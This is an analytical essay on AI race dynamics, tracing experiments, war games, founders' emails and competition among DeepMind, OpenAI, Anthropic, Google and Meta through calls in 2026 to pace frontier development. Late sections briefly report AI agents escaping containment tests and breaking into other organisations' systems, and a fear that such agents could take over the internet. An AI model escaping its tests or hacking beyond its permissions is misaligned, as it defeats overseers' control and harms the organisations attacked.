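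### From a £2 prize to a company

A player could lose at most a couple of pounds in a setback. People can afford to experiment at those stakes, so the 56% figure isn't useful for estimating how often a company would skip a safety test. Larger stakes would probably make players think harder, but it isn't obvious that players would make safer choices, because the prize grows along with the possible loss.

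Players also decided alone, within two minutes. In a company, a board or legal department can stop a reckless decision, and investors can demand one. The experiment included neither pressure, and adding both could make behaviour more or less reckless. The result on appetite for risk also doesn't carry over easily to AI developers, because it comes from ordinary people assigned to run an imaginary company. The people who run AI developers chose to enter the race and may want to win far more than most people do.

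A bigger problem is that the game spares the loser, so a cautious player could escape the danger by coming second, which offers no protection in models of shared catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han deliberately studied private risk, so their game leaves out the shared risk that worries AI researchers most.

The copying result is probably the most likely to apply to AI developers, since copying a rival's move doesn't depend much on the size of the prize. But the players saw every unsafe choice as soon as it happened, whereas developers often have to guess. The game didn't test whether people also copy unsafe moves that they only suspect, but hiding the rival's choices from some pairs would be an easy way to find out.

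### Role-playing exercises

Some researchers have tried to simulate real decisions more closely by having better-informed people act out a race. The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, which started in 2018 as a free-form scenario and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and all of them try to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world.

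*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold, and corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but gave it a lower priority in their own decisions. If that is typical, a government that relies on what companies tell it will overestimate how careful they are.

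State teams could be just as aggressive. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

These players are more plausible decision-makers than a random group from a website, but the records are much weaker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report patterns that the game's own facilitators noticed. Facilitators remember striking games better than dull ones, and they have their own views about AI races. They also help to decide what happens. The decision to block chip exports in Paris is evidence about how former officials behave in a game, but the moderator added the greater risk of invasion. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019),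 which introduced the exercise, lists educating people and raising awareness among its purposes, alongside exploring plausible futures, so the game may be a poor way to measure the dangers of racing even if it teaches them well.

The starting assumptions can matter as much as the moderator. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a participant's account of an exercise based on AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems that improve themselves become superhuman by the end of 2027. A facilitator from the forecast's team guides the players, who choose how to respond to very fast progress but have to accept that it is happening. The exercise therefore can't show whether people would race as hard if they thought superhuman AI was ten years away.

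*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of a belief. In exercises at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. However, participants already held these beliefs before the exercises, and people who expect a first-mover advantage may be more hawkish in general.

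Players in these exercises also risk less than the £2 at stake in the online game, since nobody loses a job or an investment if an imaginary company releases a dangerous model. A more useful exercise would run one scenario many times, record every decision, and tell a randomly chosen half of the company teams that a rival had cut its safety testing. Any difference between the two halves would then come from believing that the rival had done so.

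## How developers saw their rivals from 2010 to 2022

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started or reshaped companies partly because of what they guessed their rivals would do with powerful AI. The record is best for OpenAI, because a lawsuit made many of its founders' emails public. Much of the evidence about DeepMind and Anthropic comes from people looking back years later, when they knew how things had turned out.

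### DeepMind's hope for a single careful group

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers talked openly about building AGI. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco that August and hesitated just before saying the term.

Hassabis hoped that the best AI developers would work together on one team in a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby on this "singleton" idea. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis after ChatGPT came out, so the account may be influenced by hindsight.

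Shortly before DeepMind started, Legg suggested a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that stalled. It would work on general safety ideas in the background, then concentrate on making a design safe once one team made serious progress. In DeepMind's early years, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his biggest worry for the century. He also feared an arms race if large companies or governments secretly panicked. Both founders' plans needed one organisation to be far enough ahead to take its time in the final stages of development.

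Staying ahead was expensive. According to the review, the investor Peter Thiel had stopped putting in money by late 2012, and in 2014 DeepMind sold itself to Google, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Hassabis had turned down a bid from Elon Musk and a higher one from Facebook. DeepMind tried to keep some independence. According to 9to5Google's summary of Hodson's report, a contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board control of any AGI. This private agreement was unlikely to reassure people who distrusted Google.

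In a 2026 interview at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hassabis said the broad plan from 2010 had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". The hope that there would be only a single group had failed by the end of 2015.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation of court documents and of emails that OpenAI published.

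Altman made the argument, and he gave no reason for distrusting Google. A month later he sent Musk a fuller plan to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what was good for the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Musk's own reasons are known mostly from later accounts. Readers' comments under the archive quote a television interview in which he said OpenAI exists because of late-night talks with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he thought did not take AI safety seriously enough. They also quote a New York Times account of a party at which Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, which Musk later called the last straw. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013. If that is right,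 Musk tried to buy DeepMind after the quarrel and waited about two years to help start a rival, so the story probably oversimplifies his motives.

Mallaby's account is less flattering. Musk was still bitter about losing DeepMind to Google when he and another investor, Reid Hoffman, attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. After hearing DeepMind's plans, they helped launch a competitor, and Hassabis felt double-crossed.

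Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, wanted it to enter the field as a neutral group and to make people talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk told him to announce a billion dollars of funding, because a smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Two hours before the announcement on 11 December, Altman wrote that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff the next day to try to kill the project. Altman's information was second-hand, but OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after its launch.

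### What OpenAI's founders thought of DeepMind's lead

In February 2016, Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is sensible advice for a single company, because being surprised by a rival can ruin it. But if every developer follows the advice, they all hurry to match rivals who are further behind than they think, as American officials did when they overestimated the German atomic bomb project.

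Two days later, Brockman asked how much OpenAI should pay new researchers. Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He may have been describing Hassabis's singleton idea, which Hassabis considered the safest way to build AGI. If so, Musk saw it as a plan for domination.

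By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that computing power would determine who won the race. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He thought hardware fast enough to give a real chance of AGI might exist in as little as four years. OpenAI would need a lot of money to keep up, so the founders discussed turning it into a company. Musk wanted most of the shares and initial control.

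That September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" but pointed out that the proposed structure would let Musk do the same. They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later and suspended his funding until they committed to staying.

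The next alarm came in January 2018, when Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had submitted 83, while the next institutions, all universities, had submitted 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure, but Musk told OpenAI within the hour that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. He also warned that a laboratory too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing its work, since Google could copy any advance.

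Musk left the board in February. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and he thought it needed billions of dollars a year. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, with returns for its first investors capped at 100 times their money. Since Musk's forecast allowed for such a change, later events don't strictly refute it, but they do show that he underestimated how much money OpenAI could attract without him. According to the review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force, and around 2019 DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated how much models would improve with size.

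Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats the emails as evidence of how little the founders trusted their rivals. The emails were private, so they are probably franker than the public statements of the time. But the people writing them also wanted things from one another. Musk's pessimism about OpenAI in 2018, for example, supported a plan to fold it into a company he ran. The selection is also partial, because the two sides in a lawsuit had reasons to publish what helped them. OpenAI put some of the emails on its own website to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. The emails also don't show what DeepMind's leaders were writing to each other.

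Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued over its move away from its non-profit structure. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, and on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for filing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk calls the ruling a "calendar technicality" and promises to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

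### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk left its board, OpenAI published a Charter in which it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI made an unusual promise, often called the assist clause, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. As an example of a typical trigger, OpenAI described a project that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

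In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this is a promise to have no enmity towards a rival that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. If the rival believed the promise, neither side would have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. OpenAI also expected the promise to cost money, and in the draft of its 2019 announcement it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

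The Charter leaves the important judgements open, apparently for OpenAI to make. It has no test for whether a project is value-aligned or safety-conscious, and it doesn't say who would estimate the project's chance of success. The two-year trigger is only an example, with the details left to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter also doesn't explain what assisting would involve, or what OpenAI would do if two careful projects were close to success at the same time. A developer that is confident in its own progress can also decide that no rival will succeed first. OpenAI also says in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have influence, which gives it a reason to keep competing.

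In 2018, the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help was DeepMind. Seven months earlier, two of OpenAI's founders had written that DeepMind's leader might create a dictatorship. OpenAI's promise to assist a trusted rival would do little if the leading rival was the one OpenAI distrusted most.

It isn't clear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI repeated it after the release of ChatGPT, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it from the company's new operating principles. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But two months later the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. Altman also promised to be open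 about when and why the company's principles change, and he doesn't mention withdrawing the clause in the new document. It seems that OpenAI has never formally cancelled the promise but no longer treats it as central.

### Why Anthropic joined the race

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei explained why in November 2026, when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, and that success may have affected how he remembered the decision.

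Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If many organisations can build powerful AI, a careful one could make the whole industry safer by taking part. Others could adopt the safety techniques it published, and its analyses of risk would help the public oversee the industry. Good practice would also attract talented people, which would give rivals a reason to match it. This is the race to the top, which Amodei says does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

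When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies learn that they are losing staff by not having it, and they may adopt it even if they doubt that it makes anyone safer. Amodei has seen something similar with customers and the press. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is so decentralised.

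The mechanism depends on what a job candidate can see. Candidates can see a published policy, but they mostly can't see how many hours a company spends checking a model before release. Rivals might therefore copy the policy and skimp on the checking, though this reasoning isn't evidence that they did.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" between setting an example as a leading developer and speeding up the field. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a strong new competitor that narrows the lead leaves the leader less room for caution, however careful the newcomer is. Anthropic's good example has to outweigh that effect, and Amodei thinks it has. He points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though he concedes that it has made many mistakes.

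His theory is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Charter. The assist clause would make the race safer by removing a competitor near the end, whereas the race to the top works only if the careful company keeps competing and stays near the front.

### How distrust produced competitors

Altman's email of 2015 and Amodei's essay of 2026 start from a similar premise, that other people will build powerful AI whether or not the author does. That premise easily leads to the conclusion that the author's own organisation should build it too. Each founder may have been right about that, but every new laboratory made the premise truer for the next founder. The field grew from Hassabis's single group to a number of rivals, and Musk added another, xAI, after ChatGPT.

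Distrust of the leading developer explains OpenAI's founding fairly well, because Altman and Musk wrote about that distrust at the time. It explains Anthropic's founding less well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and went on to compete with it, but in his account of the founding, Amodei describes what a careful company could achieve and does not accuse OpenAI of anything.

Ambition could explain much of the same behaviour. One commenter on the email archive suspects that Musk would have found some other fault with his rivals even if he had never quarrelled with Page, because people like him and Altman want to do the most important thing themselves and believe they can do it better. On that view, they would seldom seriously consider joining someone else's project and improving it. Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind before he denounced it and the struggle over who would run OpenAI both fit this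 explanation. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, but his reviewer is not convinced and blames Altman and Musk for starting it.

Defenders of the newer laboratories can reply that having more laboratories also meant more safety research. OpenAI said in 2019 that it had about 100 employees working in three areas, one of which was safety. It later wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is generally true, researchers outside the leading companies could not have done some of this work, and fewer people could have done it if DeepMind had been the only such company.

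The reply has some merit, but some of the research would have happened anyway. Amodei was already working on AI risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Founders also overestimated what they would contribute. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, but nobody has solved it yet.

More safety research is also not enough if capabilities grow even faster, and OpenAI wrote that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress. Publishing speeds up both kinds of progress. Karpathy warned that Google could copy OpenAI's advances for free, but rivals can copy safety techniques for free too, and Amodei hoped they would. An extra laboratory therefore makes the race safer only if its safety work, including what rivals copy, reduces risk more than the speed it adds increases it.

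## How developers have seen their rivals since ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, AI developers judged one another mostly by research papers, hiring and rumour. After OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, customers and investors compared the companies too, and a rival's new product could upset a company's plans within weeks. That happened to Google in 2022, to Meta and OpenAI in early 2025, and to OpenAI again at the end of that year. In 2026 several of the companies' leaders began to say publicly that AI was advancing too fast.

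### Google's code red

ChatGPT looked like a new way to find information, so it threatened Google's $149 billion search business. Less than two weeks after its release, a council of senior Google executives met to discuss the company's AI projects. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, declared a "code red" and asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, to help review its strategy. By January 2023 Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. These details come from a New York Times report based on internal slides and unnamed insiders, which Deccan Herald carried as *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Pichai later denied declaring a code red, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*, but the slides document Google's new plans.

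Google prioritized accuracy and safety for its search demonstration but had "a lower bar" for other products. In those, it would try to reduce hateful, dangerous or misleading output, for example by blocking certain words, but did not expect to prevent it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), Google was also considering letting small numbers of people use early prototypes that met lower trust and safety standards, with a warning that they could produce false or offensive statements.

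Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that might have rivalled ChatGPT, but it had offered LaMDA to only a few people. In December 2022, Google had a new reason to think that waiting would put it at a disadvantage, although LaMDA had not become any safer. When the New York Times reported that Google might "recalibrate" how much risk it would take, Altman posted that the word obviously meant "increase", without mentioning that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had put Google under pressure. He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

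On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling reporters, "The race starts today." *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) reports that he also said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bing had about 3% of the search market and Google about 93%. Microsoft could therefore gain a lot from a chatbot that sometimes made things up, while Google was risking the reputation of a product that most internet users relied on.

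Google unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, the same week. Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, and Google's market value fell by more than $100 billion. This was partly investors punishing Google for a faulty product, as economists who study product safety would expect. But Bove also quotes an analyst, Dan Ives, who thought investors had begun to worry about whether Google could defend its search business. A company facing both concerns has reason to check its videos more carefully but also to move faster.

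The threat to search turned out to be smaller than Microsoft had hoped. Later in 2023 Nadella said his challenge to Google came from "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Google nevertheless became more secretive. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, had run his department rather like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023 he told researchers to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Secrecy made it harder for rivals to copy Google's advances, but also harder for them to judge what Google could do.

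### A Google engineer's warning about open models

In early April 2023 a senior Google engineer posted a memo on the company's internal servers arguing that while Google and OpenAI watched each other, people working on openly available models had been "quietly eating our lunch". SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023) identifies him as Luke Sernau. The memo soon spread among staff, and in May Patel and Ahmad published it in full in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

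Sernau based his argument on what had happened since March, when LLaMA, a model Meta had meant for researchers, leaked online. Within weeks, volunteers had it running on a laptop and had taught it to follow instructions. They used a method called low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a new version could cost about $100. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected customers to stop paying for a restricted model once a free one was nearly as good, and he wanted Google to publish some small models.

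He also thought Google's control over how people used its models was "a fiction", because anyone who wanted to misuse AI could download a free model instead. People often use this argument to justify lowering safeguards, saying that if a rival has none, a company's own safeguards drive away customers and protect nobody. The argument holds only if the free model is about as dangerous as the restricted one, which becomes less likely as the gap in ability between them grows.

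The evidence that open models had nearly caught up was thin. In one comparison that Sernau cited, people preferred an open model to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, a figure that counts every tie in the open model's favour. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the answers, a method Sernau himself called suspect. Hassabis and the memo's publisher both disagreed with its conclusions. Google isn't known to have changed its plans because of the memo in the following weeks, so it is better evidence of what some staff feared than of what the company believed. Sernau predicted that open models would eventually overtake OpenAI unless it became more open. That has not happened so far, and the best open-weight models were still months behind in late 2026.

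### DeepSeek and the shrinking American lead

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up backed by a hedge fund, caused alarm by releasing R1, an open reasoning model that it said performed as well as ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Share prices fell around the world on 27 January. According to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*, the chatbot's popularity had cast doubt on the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. American companies had based enormous investments on that assumption.

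Meta had particular reason to worry, because it wanted its Llama models to be the leading open models. Its director of AI infrastructure, Mathew Oldham, reportedly told colleagues that R1 might outperform even the next, unreleased Llama. *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers. Two worked on how DeepSeek had made its model so cheap to train and run, one on what data it had used, and one on whether to restructure Llama along similar lines. A Meta spokesperson described studying competitors' models as routine. Meta was also concerned about other rivals. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced up to $65 billion of AI spending, just after OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion building programme.

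OpenAI responded by speeding up. Altman called R1 "an impressive model", said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces the post. Answering questions on Reddit that Friday, he predicted that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. He also conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported.

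*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leading developer will choose less safety when it sees its lead shrink. Altman's posts partly fit that prediction, because he expected a shorter lead and promised earlier releases, but they don't establish that OpenAI chose less safety. A company can release a model sooner by skipping tests, but also by assigning more people to finish it or by no longer holding back a finished one.

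Amodei was less impressed. He called the threat to American AI companies "greatly overstated", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He thought the industry had reached a "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models, but that this would pass as developers trained larger ones. Analysts at Bank of America also thought DeepSeek's claimed training cost of $5.58 million was misleading because it left out research, experiments and data. Amodei still used DeepSeek as a new argument for tighter limits on selling chips to China, which he had already called for a few weeks earlier, as the excerpt in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* shows.

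### OpenAI's turn

Three years after Google's alarm over ChatGPT, OpenAI was worried about Google. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and immediately added it to its search engine and other products. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to OpenAI's staff on 1 December. He had already warned them to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's recovery.

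ChatGPT was still more popular than Gemini. It had 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had 650 million monthly users, a count that includes people who use it less than once a week. But OpenAI was losing money, hoped to raise another $100 billion, and had lost dozens of leading researchers to Meta and to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by its former technology chief. Gemini's rise threatened the growth that OpenAI's investors were paying for.

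Altman moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including plans for advertising. He also told staff that the following week OpenAI would release a reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. Goldman mentions no cut in safety work, and the delayed advertising shows that a hurried company can sometimes take resources from other products rather than from safety. But a week is very little time, and staff who found a problem in the new model would have known how badly the company wanted to release it.

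Goldman also quotes Pichai as saying of 2022 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later, but that at the time its own "still had a lot of issues". Google and OpenAI declared their code reds mainly in response to threats to their sales, and neither chief executive is on record as telling staff that the rival's AI was dangerous. Musk, by contrast, feared in 2016 that DeepMind would rule the world.

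### Public warnings in the summer of 2026

By 2026 some developers worried less about any one rival than about the speed of the whole field. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It gives internal figures on how much of this work Anthropic's own AI, Claude, had already taken over. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark admit that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by about four.

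Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Clark told CNN that the car they were driving had a gas pedal and no brake. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They saw less value in stopping alone, which would only change who was in front. A player in a stag hunt reasons the same way. But this position committed Anthropic to nothing for the time being, because no one had built a way to verify that other developers had slowed or paused.

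The timing of Anthropic's proposal invited suspicion. According to Quartz (2026), the company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially that same week to sell shares to the public. It had also retreated from an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* said the proposal lacked specifics. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treated it as the old call for a pause with more rational arguments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argued instead that Anthropic had understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it.

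The warning became harder to dismiss that summer, when AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems, in several cases after escaping tests that should have contained them. On 14 July Hassabis proposed an international standards body to test frontier models, and Altman, Musk and Nadella supported the idea.

Two weeks later, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace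 AI* that the statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Of the statement's first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 331 at OpenAI, 192 at Google and 63 at Meta, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Huxiu estimated that about a quarter of Anthropic's staff had signed. Around 267 people proved where they worked but kept their names off the public list. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, according to ifeng's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), which summarises an Axios report.

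Huxiu contrasts the statement with an open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and more than 30,000 others called for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. That letter came mostly from outsiders, while the people calling for a slowdown in 2026 were building the models themselves. No laboratory stopped after the 2023 letter, and Musk publicly launched his own developer, xAI, that July.

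John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, a developer that privately wants to slow down may still race if it wrongly thinks its rivals don't want to. A list of names from four competing companies makes that mistake less likely, though it doesn't show whether those companies would keep a promise.

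### Zuckerberg's objection

On 28 July, the day the statement came out, Zuckerberg (2026) argued in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal, that the important question about superintelligence was who would have access to it. He wanted "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026) and thought that giving many people powerful AI would help them defend against threats such as cyberattacks. He accepted that governments and other institutions should coordinate on some dangers, including biological ones. Quartz reported that he wanted the US government to concentrate on speeding up American AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he followed the column on 10 August, days after a Meta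 model had hacked another company, with an essay that named concentration of power as the biggest risk from AI.

Zuckerberg and the signers disagree about what makes AI dangerous. If the main risk is that one company or government ends up with too much power, having several strong rivals and giving everyone access to AI help protect against it, while giving a few institutions the power to slow or stop AI development could make things worse. If the main risk is losing control of the AI itself, each additional rival is another chance for someone to make that mistake, and giving everyone access does little to help.

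His position also suited Meta, which was behind the leaders and had built much of its reputation on open models. But a slower frontier could have helped Meta catch up, so its self-interest didn't clearly favor either side. Not everyone at Meta agreed with him. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement and wrote that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

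### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but said its details needed work. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) described how four laboratories that rarely agreed had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Berkowitz noted that Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls to slow down. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but that came mostly from outside the industry.

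Amodei gave two reasons for slowing in the essay. He thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The agent incidents also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

He had not supported slowing down earlier, he wrote, because the idea "made little sense" in 2023, when nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for signs of future misbehaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, the models had become extremely useful for such research, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

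That is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but a pause could have given people time for other work. In June, Favaro and Clark had written that arms-control inspections took decades to develop and that the world didn't have that long to learn how to verify an AI slowdown. Diplomats and engineers could have started on that problem in 2023 without a dangerous model to study. But they could have done so while training continued, so Amodei may still be right that stopping training then would have been a poor use of the opportunity.

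### Sincere alarm, politics or self-interest

Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. The midterm elections were 51 days away, some members of Congress were pleading to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. This pressure helps explain why four industry leaders spoke up on the same Saturday. It explains the earlier statements less well, because Anthropic called for a brake in June and Hassabis proposed his standards body in July, before the September rush in Congress.

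Others suspected that the leaders wanted to protect their position. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had just topped the rankings, and a commenter quoted by Huxiu asked whether the American laboratories were trying to change the rules because they were about to lose. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists related suspicions, including that the companies wanted to keep new competitors out, limit their spending or hide a shortage of computing power. Whether pacing protects a leader depends on the rule. Expensive testing required of every developer would burden small competitors most. A cap on capabilities would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Google and SpaceXAI were behind in September, so they had a selfish reason to endorse a cap, while Anthropic had more to lose from one.

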